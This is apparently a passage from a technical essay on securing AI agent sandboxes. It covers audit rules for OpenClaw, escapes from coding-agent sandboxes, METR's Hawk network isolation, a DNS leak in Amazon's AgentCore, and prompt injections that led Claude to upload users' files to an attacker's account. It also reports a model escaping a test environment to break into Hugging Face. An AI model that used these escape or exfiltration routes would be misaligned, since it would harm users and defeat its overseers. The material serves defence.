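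| Confinement | File paths and sandbox settings | Using the host's files and other resources | Whether the action stays within its folder, sandbox and size limit | 14, 12 |
| Outbound traffic | Web addresses, log lines and error messages | Sending a request or writing a log | Whether the content is safe to send or record | 13, 7 |
| Authorization | The caller's identity | Running the function the caller asked for | Whether this caller may use it | 9, 4 |

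The last column shows how many rules Zhang and colleagues wrote for two source code scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL. Semgrep looks for patterns in a program's text, and CodeQL queries a database of the program's structure. The researchers call the full set of rules ClawAudit.

An auditor classifies a flaw by going through the boundaries in order and stopping at the first one where a check is missing. The categories are not cleanly separated. The paper gives path traversal, in which a file name leads out of the permitted folder, as an example of an execution flaw, but puts the detection rules for it in the confinement category.

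### 446 published flaws

Zhang and colleagues took their test cases from flaws that OpenClaw's maintainers had already confirmed. The maintainers published 602 security advisories between 31 January and 15 May 2026, nearly six a day. For each one, Zhang and colleagues looked for the code change that repaired the flaw and downloaded the affected files as they stood just before it. They dropped 130 advisories because they couldn't find the repair and 26 because the files contained no JavaScript or TypeScript, which left 446. (An appendix puts the number of advisories with a link to the repair at 365, which is hard to reconcile with this total.)

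The maintainers and GitHub's reviewers had rated 12 of the flaws critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low, and had labelled each by type. Six labels for missing or faulty access checks account for 146 entries. These represent at most a third of the advisories, because one advisory may have several labels. Zhang and colleagues also assigned every advisory to a boundary, but they published totals only by severity and type. The number of rules for each boundary doesn't show how many flaws it had, because a boundary with fewer flaws can need more rules if those flaws take more forms in code.

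The table shows how CodeQL performed on some of these types, first with its standard security queries and then with ClawAudit's added.

| Type of flaw | Advisories | Detected by standard queries | Detected with ClawAudit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass of an authorization check | 77 | 9% | 81% |
| Path traversal | 31 | 16% | 81% |
| Command injection | 30 | 20% | 80% |
| Fetching an address that an attacker chose | 20 | 10% | 80% |
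| Blocklist with a missing entry | 16 | 13% | 50% |
| Following a link to a file outside the permitted folder | 15 | 20% | 87% |

To test the rules on unfamiliar flaws, Zhang and colleagues wrote them using only the 229 advisories from before 1 April, then ran them once on the 217 later ones. Semgrep's standard rules detected 47 of the later flaws and CodeQL's detected 30. With ClawAudit, Semgrep detected 145 and CodeQL detected 163.

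These figures probably overstate how well the rules find flaws. Zhang and colleagues counted a flaw as detected if a rule raised a warning anywhere in a file that the repair had changed, even if the warning concerned something else. They had no comparison set of files without flaws, so the results don't show how many detections happened by chance. Running the rules again on the repaired files would have helped, since a rule that had really found the flaw should then have stopped raising the warning.

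### What a source audit cannot show

Zhang and colleagues also ran ClawAudit on all 16,433 files of OpenClaw as it stood on 5 June. Semgrep produced 3,473 warnings and CodeQL 3,756. One reviewer checked 25 from each and judged three in each sample to be correct, so a developer would have to read about eight warnings to find a correct one. A correct warning meant only that the code matched the pattern in the rule, not that an attacker could exploit it.

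Many false alarms came from how the rules identify untrusted data. A typical rule flags a file path that contains a variable with a name like `input` or `filename` if it finds no check in the same function. But the variable may hold a value the user typed, and the check may be in another file. The six correct warnings all came from narrow rules, such as one that flags a sandbox that is off by default.

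A source audit is weakest where the code looks right and the auditor would have to know the developer's intention to see that it is wrong. For example, a blocklist with a missing entry looks like a complete one, and a function that opens a customer's conversation may contain an access check but apply it to the wrong customer. Source code also can't show how users configure the program or whether the sandbox withstands an attack. The 446 flaws are all ones that somebody reported, so they are no evidence about kinds of flaw that no one has looked for.

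The audit tested only OpenClaw. Zhang and colleagues expect other local agents to have similar flaws because they have similar parts, but they leave this to later work. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) provides some support from a different kind of agent. Pasquini and colleagues attacked 12 open-source agents that test the security of computer networks. Most of these agents have an orchestrator that directs the work and a sandboxed worker that runs commands. They found a way to take over the operator's computer through 10 of the 12. Three had no sandbox, so seven of the nine with a sandbox failed to protect the host. The main causes were weak separation between the parts and components with more rights than they needed. Pasquini and colleagues recommend designing the host on the assumption that the model and the worker are malicious, as Prasakis does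 for coding agents.

### Objects rebuilt from a sandbox's reply

Hugging Face's smolagents is a library for agents that act by writing Python code. It can run this code in a sandbox on another machine, which sends back the result. The sandbox used to send results in Python's pickle format, and the host loaded them to rebuild the original objects. Loading a pickle can run code hidden in it, which is also a risk with the variables that RLM saves from its container.

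The host wrongly assumed that a reply was safe to load because it came from a sandbox the host had started. A hostile script could therefore use its return value to run code on the host, which the remote sandbox was meant to prevent. The user's credentials were likely to be on the host.

According to *(0Day) Hugging Face smolagents Remote Python Executor Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025), Zero Day Initiative researchers reported the flaw on 9 December 2025 through a bug bounty programme, which rejected the report as out of scope. The vendor then closed the case as a duplicate of another report. The researchers published their advisory on 18 December, and the only precaution they could suggest was to limit use of the library.

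The public records differ on which versions are safe. GitLab's *CVE-2025-14931* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 10 out of 10, lists versions up to 1.23.0 as affected, and still listed no fix in June 2026. Aikido's *smolagents is vulnerable to Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) lists version 1.24.0 as affected and 1.25.0 as the fixed version, so 1.25.0 or later is the safer choice.

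Hugging Face's *Python code executors* describes the repaired behaviour. By default, the library now exchanges values only as JSON, a format for numbers, text, lists and simple records, which the host can read without running any code. A prefix on each value identifies its format, and the host rejects values without one. The restriction to JSON prevents scripts from returning most custom objects. If the mail-order shop's script trained a program to classify emails, the script would have to return the classifications rather than the program.

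Developers can turn pickle back on, but Hugging Face advises this only for those who "fully trust the execution environment", and few of them would need a sandbox. With pickle on, the library tries JSON first when it packs a value, but this is unlikely to stop an attacker, because a hostile guest can choose the format of its own reply.

### HTML from a sandboxed frame

A sandbox can also be part of a web page. When ChatGPT writes a web page, it can show a working preview in a frame, which is a separate page inside the main one. The browser treats the frame as a different website, so code in the preview can't read the ChatGPT page around it, where the user is signed in. The preview is the guest, and the ChatGPT page is the host.

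Browsers let frames send messages to the page around them. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Parameter found a part of the ChatGPT page that accepted such messages. This part belonged to MathLive, a library that ChatGPT loaded for its interactive graphs and that includes an on-screen keyboard for formulas. *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts* (Willison, 2026) explains that the keyboard's code inserted HTML from a message into the page without checking which frame had sent it. Its developers had apparently assumed that only other parts of the keyboard would send messages.

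An attacker could therefore share a ChatGPT conversation that contained a hostile preview. If a signed-in user opened the link, the attacker's code could run in the main page, read the user's private conversations and act on the user's behalf. The page restricted which scripts it could run, but the researchers bypassed those restrictions. They tested the flaw only on their own accounts and found no sign that anyone had used it against real users.

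OpenAI blocked the attack on 26 October, eight days after the report. According to Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026), MathLive's developers released version 0.111.2 on 31 October, which accepts messages only from the page's own origin (in effect, its own website) unless a developer allows others. The check is reliable because the browser supplies the sender's origin, which the sender can't forge. A host is safer if it also inserts the message contents as plain text wherever it can, so that even an approved sender can't add active elements to the page.

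The frame had worked as OpenAI intended, but a library on the host's side created the opening. Developers who list the channels between a guest and its host should therefore include any that their libraries add.

### A control interface within the guest's reach

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) presents seven findings by the company Pillar Security about the coding agents Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. One finding was that Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI restricted the agent's own process, but the agent could still reach the socket that controls Docker on the user's computer.

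A daemon, a background program that creates and manages containers, listens on this socket. It runs outside the agent's sandbox and has far more access to the computer. On an ordinary installation, it carries out requests from any program that can open the socket, without requiring a password. The message here was a routine management request, and the mistake was to assume that any program able to send one was acting for the user. This made the daemon a confused deputy. Cohen and colleagues list the flaw as fixed.

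The simplest repair is to keep the socket out of the sandbox, but some agents need to build and run containers. Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs each agent in a small virtual machine, gives every sandbox its own Docker engine. According to Docker's documentation, this engine has no connection to the one on the host. The agent can therefore manage its own containers but not the user's.

If a control interface has to be on a network, it needs a credential that the guest doesn't have. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the agent had used a Modal customer's sandboxes, whose interface let anyone on the internet run code in them without authentication. Willison's *59 posts tagged “sandboxing”* reproduces the statement, in which Bubna adds that nobody had compromised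 Modal's isolation.

An interface that accepts connections only from the same computer isn't necessarily safe, because the guest may be running on that computer. For example, Willison has released sandbox servers with a page where the user can change the list of permitted destinations while code is running. If sandboxed code could use such a page, it could add its own destinations to the list.

### Project files that host tools run

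Four of Pillar's seven findings involved files that the agent was allowed to write. A coding agent needs to edit the user's project, so its sandbox usually lets it write to the project folder. Programs outside the sandbox also read that folder, and some of them run what they find there.

In one case, the agent changed the Python interpreter in a project's folder. Cursor's Python extension, which ran outside the sandbox, searched the project for interpreters and ran the changed one as part of the search. The agent's code then ran with the user's permissions, even though the agent had never left its sandbox. The interpreter file acted as a message from the sandbox to the host, and the extension wrongly treated everything in the project as coming from someone the user trusted.

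Cursor's developers have fixed this flaw and another in which the agent could write a settings file that made the host run commands. Google's Antigravity had a similar problem with a file that defines automatic tasks. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, three vendors patched their products, while Google downgraded its two findings. Google considered the attacks difficult because the user would first have to trust a hostile project or fall for a deception. But developers often open strangers' projects, so this may not be much of an obstacle.

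A sandbox can block changes to a list of files known to be dangerous, but such a list is hard to complete. Cursor's protection of Git's settings relied partly on the usual name of the folder that holds them, but Git also accepts other names. ClawAudit detected this kind of flaw least well in OpenClaw, so a scan of Cursor's source might also have missed it.

Cohen and colleagues recommend running helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent. Where this isn't possible, the host should ask the user before it acts on an automation file that the agent has created or changed. To do this, the host has to record who wrote each file. Ordinary file systems don't record this in enough detail, since an agent often runs under the user's own account.

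### Plain data with a schema

JSON prevents the fault in smolagents, but a host that accepts any valid JSON can still receive a misleading or enormous reply. A schema, which specifies the fields a message may contain and the values each allows, rules out much more.

Suppose the mail-order shop's script returns its table of complaints as JSON. The developer could allow at most 50 rows. Each row would have a category from a fixed list and two whole numbers between 0 and 40,000, one for complaints before the spring and one for those since. The host would reject a negative number, an extra field or a category that isn't on the list.

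This schema also keeps prompt injections out of the table, which the host puts into the model's next prompt. A row that contains only a known category and two numbers can't hold a sentence from a hostile email. However, the script also can't report a kind of complaint that the developer didn't foresee. The developer could add a short text field for new categories, but that would give an attacker a little space for an injection.

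A schema doesn't check whether the numbers are true. If a hostile script reports 3,000 late deliveries instead of 300, the table still passes. The host could catch some errors by checking that the totals don't exceed the number of emails, and the owner could check a small sample of the results against the emails.

The host also needs a limit on message size, which it should enforce before parsing, because a huge message can exhaust the host's memory before the schema check begins. Fifty rows of about 200 bytes take up 10 KB, so a 100 KB limit would leave plenty of room. OpenClaw's advisories include 17 for exhaustion of memory or other resources. Inspect's limit on nested tool arguments is a similar precaution.

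### A live folder or a private clone

A schema works for a table but not for a software project, where the guest has to return program code. The host can instead keep the guest's files separate until someone has reviewed them, as Ghosh's Tracekit Box does with its patches. Docker Sandboxes lets the user choose between a shared folder and a separate copy.

By default, the command that starts a sandbox mounts the current folder directly, so the agent edits the user's own files and each change appears on the host immediately. With the `--clone` option, the agent can read the user's repository but not change it, and works on a private copy inside the virtual machine.

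| | Direct mount | Clone |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience | The user sees each edit at once in their usual editor | The user has to bring the finished work back to the host |
| Damage to existing files | The agent can overwrite or delete them, including work the user hasn't saved elsewhere | The user's files stay as they were |
| Programs on the host | They may run a changed file before the user has reviewed it | They can't run the agent's version until the user brings it back |
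| Review | The user must check changes in place, and check Git hooks separately | The user can review all the changes before accepting any |

Docker warns people who use direct mounts to review changes before they run any modified code. The files to check include build scripts, editor tasks, settings for AI tools and the configuration of automatic tests. Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at moments such as a commit, need special attention because they are in Git's own folder and the usual command for listing changes, `git diff`, doesn't show them. A user could find nothing wrong in that command's output and then run a hostile hook by committing.

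The clone handles hooks particularly well because Git doesn't normally copy them when a user fetches commits from another repository. Fetching does copy the project's build scripts and test configurations, so the user still has to read those before running anything. An ordinary clone also omits uncommitted changes, so the user may have to commit unfinished work before the agent can build on it.

The extra steps are a nuisance for someone who watches the agent and tries each change as it appears. They add little work when an agent runs unattended for an hour, since the user would have to review the result anyway. The clone therefore seems the better choice for unattended work, even though it isn't the default.

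A clone protects the project folder but not the sandbox's other connections to the host. An SSH agent, for example, is a program that holds keys for logging in to other machines. If the user has one running, Docker Sandboxes forwards the agent's socket into the virtual machine. The guest can't read the keys, but it can request signatures made with them. Tool servers the user has registered on the host also run there, with the host's permissions.

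Some agents also share a folder of skills across sandboxes. If one sandbox can write to that folder, it can change instructions or scripts that an agent in another sandbox will use later, even if that agent has only read access. Docker's documentation describes the folder's default as read-only in one place and writable in another, so users who want isolated sandboxes should choose the setting themselves.

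## METR's Hawk: no model key in the sandbox and few ways out

Keeping a coding agent away from the user's files doesn't restrict its network access. METR needs strict control over both because some of its evaluations test whether agents can attack computer systems. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes how Hawk, METR's platform for running Inspect, starts each sandbox with almost no network access and lets evaluators add only what a task needs.

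Hawk runs its sandboxes in a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines on which Kubernetes starts and stops containers. Each sandbox serves one sample, or test case. Researchers launch tasks in batches called eval sets.

### Runner, gateway and sandbox

The host is a program called the runner. When the agent issues a command, the runner starts it in the sandbox and collects the output. When the agent calls the model, the runner sends the request to Middleman, Hawk's gateway, with a short-lived token that normally belongs to the person who launched the run. Middleman checks whether the token permits the requested model, then contacts the provider with the provider's key. Agents that run entirely inside the sandbox can reach the runner through Inspect's bridge.

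| | Sandbox | Runner | Middleman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's key | No | No | Yes |
| Token for Middleman | No | Yes | Checks it |
| Middleman's address | No | Yes | Not applicable |
| Internet access | None by default | Open | Sends each provider key only to approved hosts |

An attacker who controls everything in the sandbox finds no provider key to copy, and can't call Middleman as the researcher or use the researcher's access to other models. The missing token and the network rules matter more than withholding Middleman's address, which probably adds little because an attacker might guess the address.

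The attacker can still put hostile text in a command's output, or send model requests if the agent uses the bridge.

Hawk guards against one likely mistake by evaluators too. If an eval set's configuration contains an API key for a model, Hawk rejects it.

### The runner's open network

The runner has to reach Middleman and download software, so METR leaves its outbound network access open. The runner also installs and runs the packages that contain an eval set's tasks. A malicious package would therefore start on the host's side of the trust boundary, with internet access and no sandbox to escape. A hostile guest could also run code there by exploiting a fault in how the runner reads the guest's messages, like the pickle fault in smolagents.

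METR's *Security* explains that, in the ordinary mode, the runner holds the access token of the person who launched the run. Code in the runner could use that token to read the history of that person's model requests through Middleman. If the person were a Hawk administrator, the code could also resume other people's runs and alter their results. METR therefore prefers that administrators use a separate account for daily work. An eval set can also run with restricted credentials, which belong to the run rather than to the person.

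The token expires quickly, which limits what an attacker can do with a copy. This gives less protection against code that stays in the runner, because the runner renews the token during a long run.

For private code, Hawk can give the runner a GitHub token that reads a single repository and expires after an hour. For public packages, an eval set may name a Git branch, whose contents can change after the evaluator has reviewed them. Hawk warns about this by default, and an operator can make it require an exact commit instead.

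Middleman keeps the provider keys where the runner can't access them, but a user who bypasses the gateway with a personal key puts that key in the runner. According to METR's *LLM Proxy (Middleman)*, administrators can change the address to which Middleman forwards requests for a model, so Middleman also checks a separate list of the hosts that may receive each key. Operators set this list when they deploy the system, so someone who controlled only the model settings couldn't redirect a key to their own server.

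### Who may open the network

Hawk has two isolation levels. At `standard`, the author of a task decides what its sandbox can reach. At `strict`, the researcher who launches the eval set decides, and Hawk won't start a task that requests internet access if the eval set allows none. METR's *Isolation Levels* recommends `strict` for any evaluation that can run under it. `strict` is particularly useful when a researcher runs tasks that someone else wrote.

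The levels also differ in how hard they are to escape. A `standard` sandbox is usually an ordinary container, so code that exploited a kernel bug might bypass the network rules. At `strict`, Hawk normally adds gVisor or a small virtual machine. These hardened runtimes don't give a sandbox access to a GPU, so the researcher has to permit an ordinary container for the part of a task that needs a GPU.

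### From no connection to a permitted request

By default, a sandbox can reach only the cluster's DNS server and the other containers in its sample. A task might use several containers if, for example, the agent has to attack a test server. The evaluator can cut a container off from the network completely, which is useful if it holds hidden tests or reference solutions. The runner can still read that container's files because it connects through Kubernetes instead of the sandbox's network.

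If a task needs the internet, a researcher using `strict` can list the allowed hosts by exact name. An entry for `example.com` doesn't cover `api.example.com`, and Hawk rejects wildcards such as `*.example.com`. A single download may need several entries, since services often keep their files on other hosts. If the researcher forgets one, the connection fails inside the sample without an error from Hawk, and the agent may then fail the task for a reason unrelated to its ability.

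The owner of a host name can change the address it points to. On most `strict` sandboxes, requests to named hosts go through an egress proxy, a server outside the sandbox that checks them. The proxy refuses to connect if a name leads to a private address, which might belong to one of METR's internal machines.

The proxy also checks the HTTP method of each request the guest makes, such as GET for reading a page or POST for sending data. For a named host, the proxy accepts GET and two other methods that normally don't change anything, with a request body of at most one byte. Researchers can write more detailed rules that permit particular methods and paths.

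Path rules work only if the proxy and the destination interpret a path the same way. Otherwise, the proxy might approve one request while the server carries out another. Because the same path can be written in several ways, such as with doubled slashes or encoded letters, the proxy converts it to a standard form, checks that form against the rules and forwards that same form. It also removes headers that some servers use to override the method or path.

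A rule can also attach a credential. The researcher gives the secret to Hawk, and the proxy adds it to each matching HTTPS request in place of the guest's own authorization header. As in Anthropic's Managed Agents, the guest can use the credential without reading it. METR warns that the guest may still be able to send a different key elsewhere in the request, so the rule restricts which paths the guest can reach but not necessarily which account it uses. If a permitted page repeats the request headers in its reply, the agent could also read the secret there.

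The secret is stored in several places outside the sandbox, including the runner and the proxy. On deployments that use gVisor for `strict`, a proxy may share a machine with other people's sandboxes. METR says someone who took over that machine could read the proxy's credentials.

Some restrictions apply regardless of what the task or researcher permits. Cloud machines can usually query a fixed internal address for metadata, which may include temporary credentials for the cloud account. Hawk's network rules block two such addresses on Amazon's cloud, along with the main private network. In an AWS Nitro Sandbox, the virtual machine answers some metadata requests itself. These requests never cross the network where the rules apply, so the runner adds a separate policy to deny them.

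The strictest designs also hide real internet addresses from the guest. On Kata's `lockdown` network, the virtual machine has no network card, and a relay carries its connections to a proxy outside. When the guest looks up a host name, the machine running the sandbox returns a placeholder address. The guest connects to the placeholder, and the proxy checks the requested name against a list before connecting to the real host. The guest can't bypass the list by using a real address it has learned elsewhere.

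### A package, a clone and a push

Suppose an agent's task in an evaluation is to repair the program that calculates the mail-order shop's refunds. The agent needs a library from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and the program's source code from GitHub. The researcher uses `strict` and allows `pypi.org`, `files.pythonhosted.org` and `github.com`.

The package installer downloads from the first two hosts with GET requests, which the proxy allows. To clone the source code, Git starts with a GET request, then uses POST to request the data it needs from GitHub. The proxy therefore makes an exception to its ban on POST for the requests that cloning and fetching use on GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket. A push sends its data to a different path, which the proxy blocks.

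Kata's `lockdown` and `peer` networks have their own proxy, which gives a different result for uploads to a package index.

| Request to a listed host | Hawk's egress proxy | Kata's own proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Download a package | Allowed | Allowed |
| Clone from GitHub | Allowed | Allowed |
| Push to GitHub | Refused | Refused |
| Upload to a package index with POST | Refused | Allowed |
| GET with sandbox data in the web address | Allowed | Allowed |

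The third row doesn't always hold. If an operator has turned off Hawk's egress proxy, each host the researcher names accepts every kind of request, except on the two Kata networks. Researchers therefore need to know which proxy their deployment uses before relying on a push being refused.

The agent can also clone any public repository on GitHub, and one of them might contain a published solution to the task. With Hawk's proxy, the researcher could permit only the two paths that Git needs to clone from the shop's organization. The researcher would also have to remove `github.com` from the general list, because otherwise a request that didn't match the narrow rule would still match the general one.

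### What can still get out

The guest can still send data even if uploads are banned. METR notes that the path, query and headers of a permitted GET request can all carry information. The data would go to an approved host, so an outside attacker would also need a way to get it from there. A GET request can also change things on some websites, even though the method is meant for reading.

Some researchers will allow access to the whole internet because a task needs it. In many of Hawk's configurations, this removes the egress proxy that limits request methods and logs requests. The sandbox still can't reach METR's internal machines.

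All outbound traffic from Hawk uses a shared public address. If another organization configured its server to trust that address, the server would also accept connections from METR's sandboxes. A credential for each permitted service would be safer.

The proxy's log can help an evaluator see what an agent contacted, but a missing entry doesn't prove that the agent never made the request. The proxy limits how many refusals it records, and a sandbox that makes enough requests can push older lines out of the archive.

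Hawk doesn't test a sandbox for leaks before a run. METR tells evaluators to inspect the final network settings, especially to check that general internet access appears only where they intended it. Evaluators also need to check the sandbox provider, because a task that runs in Docker on a researcher's laptop doesn't get the Kubernetes cluster's rules that block access to metadata addresses and other samples.

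The network rules don't cover provider-run tools such as web search, and METR advises evaluators to treat enabling one as granting network access.

They also can't determine whether an action at a permitted destination is acceptable. An agent given access to a server for an evaluation may damage that server through valid requests. METR writes that isolation controls "where the agent can go, not what it does" and recommends human approval of tool calls for high-risk runs.

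### Name lookups in Amazon's AgentCore

A guest may be able to communicate through DNS even when it can't open an ordinary connection. If a DNS server has no stored answer for a name, it passes the query to a server that the name's owner controls. The guest can therefore send the owner data in the query and receive data in the answer.

Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter runs code for AI agents in small virtual machines. Amazon originally advertised its sandbox mode as providing "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) shows that code in this mode could still look up public domain names, and that these lookups alone were enough to exchange messages with an outside server and control the sandbox remotely.

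The researchers reported the problem on 1 September 2025. Amazon deployed a fix in November but withdrew it, and in December it decided to change the documentation instead. BeyondTrust published the finding on 16 March 2026. Amazon replied that the service was working as expected, that sandbox mode gave access only to Amazon's S3 storage service, and that lookups were enabled so that S3 would work. AWS's *Resource management* now describes the mode as having "limited external network access to AWS services".

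Amazon's explanation accounts for only some of the lookups, because a guest that uses S3 needs the addresses of Amazon's servers but doesn't need answers from a server that a stranger controls. According to BeyondTrust, Amazon closed the channel in April 2026, after the publication. Sandbox mode still offers S3, so the open lookups don't seem to have been necessary.

The virtual machine's isolation wasn't at fault. How much an attacker could steal depended largely on the permissions the customer had given the interpreter. A default role in Amazon's starter toolkit could read every S3 bucket in the customer's account and had full access to the secrets in Secrets Manager. With that role, even a small channel could expose much more than the files a task needed.

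Before the April fix, Amazon advised customers who wanted complete isolation to use VPC mode, which connects the interpreter to the customer's own private network. The Hacker News reported that Amazon also recommended a DNS firewall to filter lookups. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* (Gębala, 2026) reported that on 26 April VPC mode still let data out through DNS unless the customer had added a firewall, although Amazon had by then tightened sandbox mode. Customers who had switched to VPC mode without adding the firewall were therefore less protected against this leak than those who had stayed in sandbox mode.

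Hawk's default sandbox can also reach a DNS server. If that server passes lookups to the internet, sandboxed code could use them to send data out, so an evaluator who needs complete isolation should check whether it does. A container with `network_mode: none` can't contact the server at all. Returning placeholder answers for names that aren't on the allowlist should also block this route for those names, because the machine outside the sandbox can answer without contacting the name owner's server.

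### An allowlist includes what its entries can reach

*Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported on 13 October that a certificate-checking flaw in Vercel Sandbox could let an agent send data to unapproved destinations, and that Vercel had no patch yet. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models gained internet access through a package service during the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, although their test environment had no direct internet connection.

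In such a case, a network filter can correctly approve the first connection and still fail to contain the guest. The approved server has its own network access and may contact other machines in response to what the guest sends. An allowlist therefore gives the guest indirect access to any machine that the listed servers can be made to contact. METR similarly warns that if a server in a permitted address range relays traffic, the sandbox can reach the destinations it relays to.

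Before adding an entry, the evaluator should check what the server fetches or forwards on request, and who can read the data it receives. A package server that holds only a fixed set of files and has no internet connection is safer than one that downloads missing packages on demand. Both still need security updates, because the guest can send them hostile requests.

Hawk's egress proxy won't connect to a package server at a private address, so listing an internal one won't work. The evaluator may find it easier to install the packages in the container's image before the run. The shop's refund program could go into the image too, and the sandbox would then need no internet access. But without that access, the agent couldn't download a library the evaluator forgot, so the evaluator should try the task in the finished image before using it to judge an agent.

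## The model provider as a permitted destination

Data can leak through a permitted server that relays it to another machine. It can also leak through a model provider that relays nothing, because the provider's API may store files for anyone with an account, including an attacker. In October 2025 and January 2026, security researchers showed that hostile instructions could make Claude send files out of its sandboxes this way, through Anthropic's API.

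### Files in a stranger's account

The first report concerned the container in which Claude runs code for users of the chat product claude.ai. Unlike the container for programmatic tool calling, this one had network access. The default setting, "Package managers only", allowed access to a short list of domains, and the researcher Johann Rehberger noticed that the first entry was `api.anthropic.com`.

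Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes an attack that entry made possible. A user asks Claude to summarize a document that contains a prompt injection and an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude follows the injection and runs code that uploads a file to the Files API, which stores files for later use in model queries. Because the code uses the attacker's key, the file goes into the attacker's account. In Rehberger's demonstration, the file held the user's latest conversation with Claude. Each upload could be up to 30 MB, so three would be enough for the mail-order shop's 40,000 emails if they averaged 2 KB each.

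Rehberger reported the fault on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, treating the fault as a model safety issue, but Rehberger considered it a security vulnerability in the default network settings. By 30 October, Anthropic had confirmed that such leaks are in scope and that it had closed the report by mistake.

Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work, came out in January 2026 with the same fault. It ran code in a virtual machine on the user's computer and had access to a folder the user selected. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days after the launch, shows a hidden injection in one file leading Cowork to upload another file from a folder of property documents to an attacker's account. The uploaded file was a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial Social Security numbers. Nobody had to approve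 any step. That test used Claude Haiku, but the stronger Opus 4.5 leaked customer records in a second test.

According to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, Anthropic acknowledged the risk and was updating Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* confirms the leak and describes the fix. A proxy inside the virtual machine now intercepts requests to Anthropic's API. It passes only those with the session token that Anthropic issued to that machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch other addresses.

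Anthropic describes this repair only for Cowork, not for the claude.ai container that Rehberger tested. Embrace The Red suggests that claude.ai users with confidential files turn off network access or allow only the domains they need. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Cowork's web search and page-fetching tools still bypass the network controls.

### Whose account the request uses

A request to a provider's API has a destination, an operation and an account. Cowork's network rule checked only the destination. A provider serves all its customers at the same address, so approving the address also approved uploads to another customer's account. Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", which permits every function the domain offers. The same reasoning applies to any shared service that accepts uploads, such as a code host or a storage service. Checking only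 the destination can be enough for a server that only one organization uses, since every account on it belongs to that organization.

Keeping the operator's keys out of the sandbox doesn't prevent this leak, because the attacker supplies the key. Claude was a confused deputy when it read the files, since the attacker had no right to read them. The upload needed only the attacker's authority.

The provider can't easily detect the problem, because an upload from Cowork looks like an upload from any other customer. A filter that sees only encrypted traffic can't detect it either, because it may see the server's name but can't read the key inside the request. Some component near the guest has to decrypt the request and check whose key it contains.

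Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine, reasoning that a request's origin can be determined only there. The drawback is that the proxy is then on the guest's side of the trust boundary, like Daytona's broker. A proxy on the user's computer but outside the virtual machine could also identify which connection came from the guest, and it would be harder for the guest to reach.

A simpler repair may be to block the virtual machine's access to Anthropic's API. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved Cowork's agent loop out of the virtual machine, which still runs the code. Anthropic did this for reliability, but if model queries no longer start inside the virtual machine, the code there may not need the API.

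Better models reduce the risk but don't remove it. On a prompt injection benchmark, Anthropic found that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. The result was much worse in an internal exercise in February 2026, where the instructions came from the user. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt that looked like routine work, and Claude sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. User approval isn't a dependable safeguard either, since Claude Code's users approved about 93% of the requests they saw.

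### A local name for the model

NVIDIA's *Inference Routing* describes how OpenShell, the company's system for running agents in sandboxes, can give the guest access to a model without access to the provider's domain. A program in the sandbox sends its request to `https://inference.local`. OpenShell intercepts the request and refuses it unless its method and path match a supported kind of query. If the request is accepted, OpenShell discards the guest's credentials and most of the request's headers, replaces the model name with the operator's choice, adds the operator's key and forwards the request to the backend the operator configured.

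The upload that worked in Cowork would fail here because OpenShell would discard the attacker's key. OpenShell would also refuse the request to the Files API, since with an Anthropic backend it accepts only requests for model replies. Some client libraries won't start without a key, so the developer gives them a meaningless placeholder.

This interface gives the guest more choice than `llm_query()`, which accepts only text, but it lets existing agents such as Claude Code run without changes. For Anthropic models, the guest can still send the `anthropic-beta` header, which Inspect's bridge withholds by default. NVIDIA's documentation describes checks on paths, headers and model names, but not on the tools listed in a request. An operator should therefore test whether a guest can request provider-run tools such as web search.

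The local name protects only requests that use it. If OpenShell's network policy also allows `api.anthropic.com`, the guest can connect there directly with any key, and OpenShell treats the connection like other outbound traffic. The gateway helps against this leak only if the operator leaves the providers' own domains out of the policy.

All the sandboxes on a gateway share one provider and one model. If the shop may send product descriptions to a cloud provider but must keep customer emails on its own machines, it needs two gateways. A change of backend reaches running sandboxes within about five seconds. This helps an operator replace a stolen key quickly, but switching from a local model to a cloud provider would also send data from every task in progress to that provider.

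NVIDIA uses the same route in NemoClaw, another of its agent products. According to NVIDIA's *About Inference Routing*, this keeps the credentials and the choice of provider outside the sandbox.

### One 10 MB file, four designs

Suppose a hostile script in the shop's sandbox tries to send out a 10 MB text file of customer emails. The script has an API key for the attacker's account, and the sandbox's only outbound route leads to the model. The provider's API offers file storage. If the shop has a gateway, it holds the shop's key.

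If the script has to put the file into prompts, it sends all 10 million characters, or about 2.5 million tokens. At 500,000 characters per prompt, that takes 20 queries. At the prices assumed for the *Monte Cristo* example, the input costs $0.63 with the cheap model or $7.50 with the expensive one.

| Design | Where the file ends up | Who can read it | What the script can spend |
|---|---|---|---|
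| (a) The provider's domain is on the allowlist | The attacker's account | The attacker and the provider | The attacker's money, and the shop's if the sandbox also holds a key |
| (b) A gateway replaces credentials but passes every API endpoint | The shop's account, as a stored file | The provider, the gateway's operator and anyone with access to the shop's account | Anything the shop's key permits |
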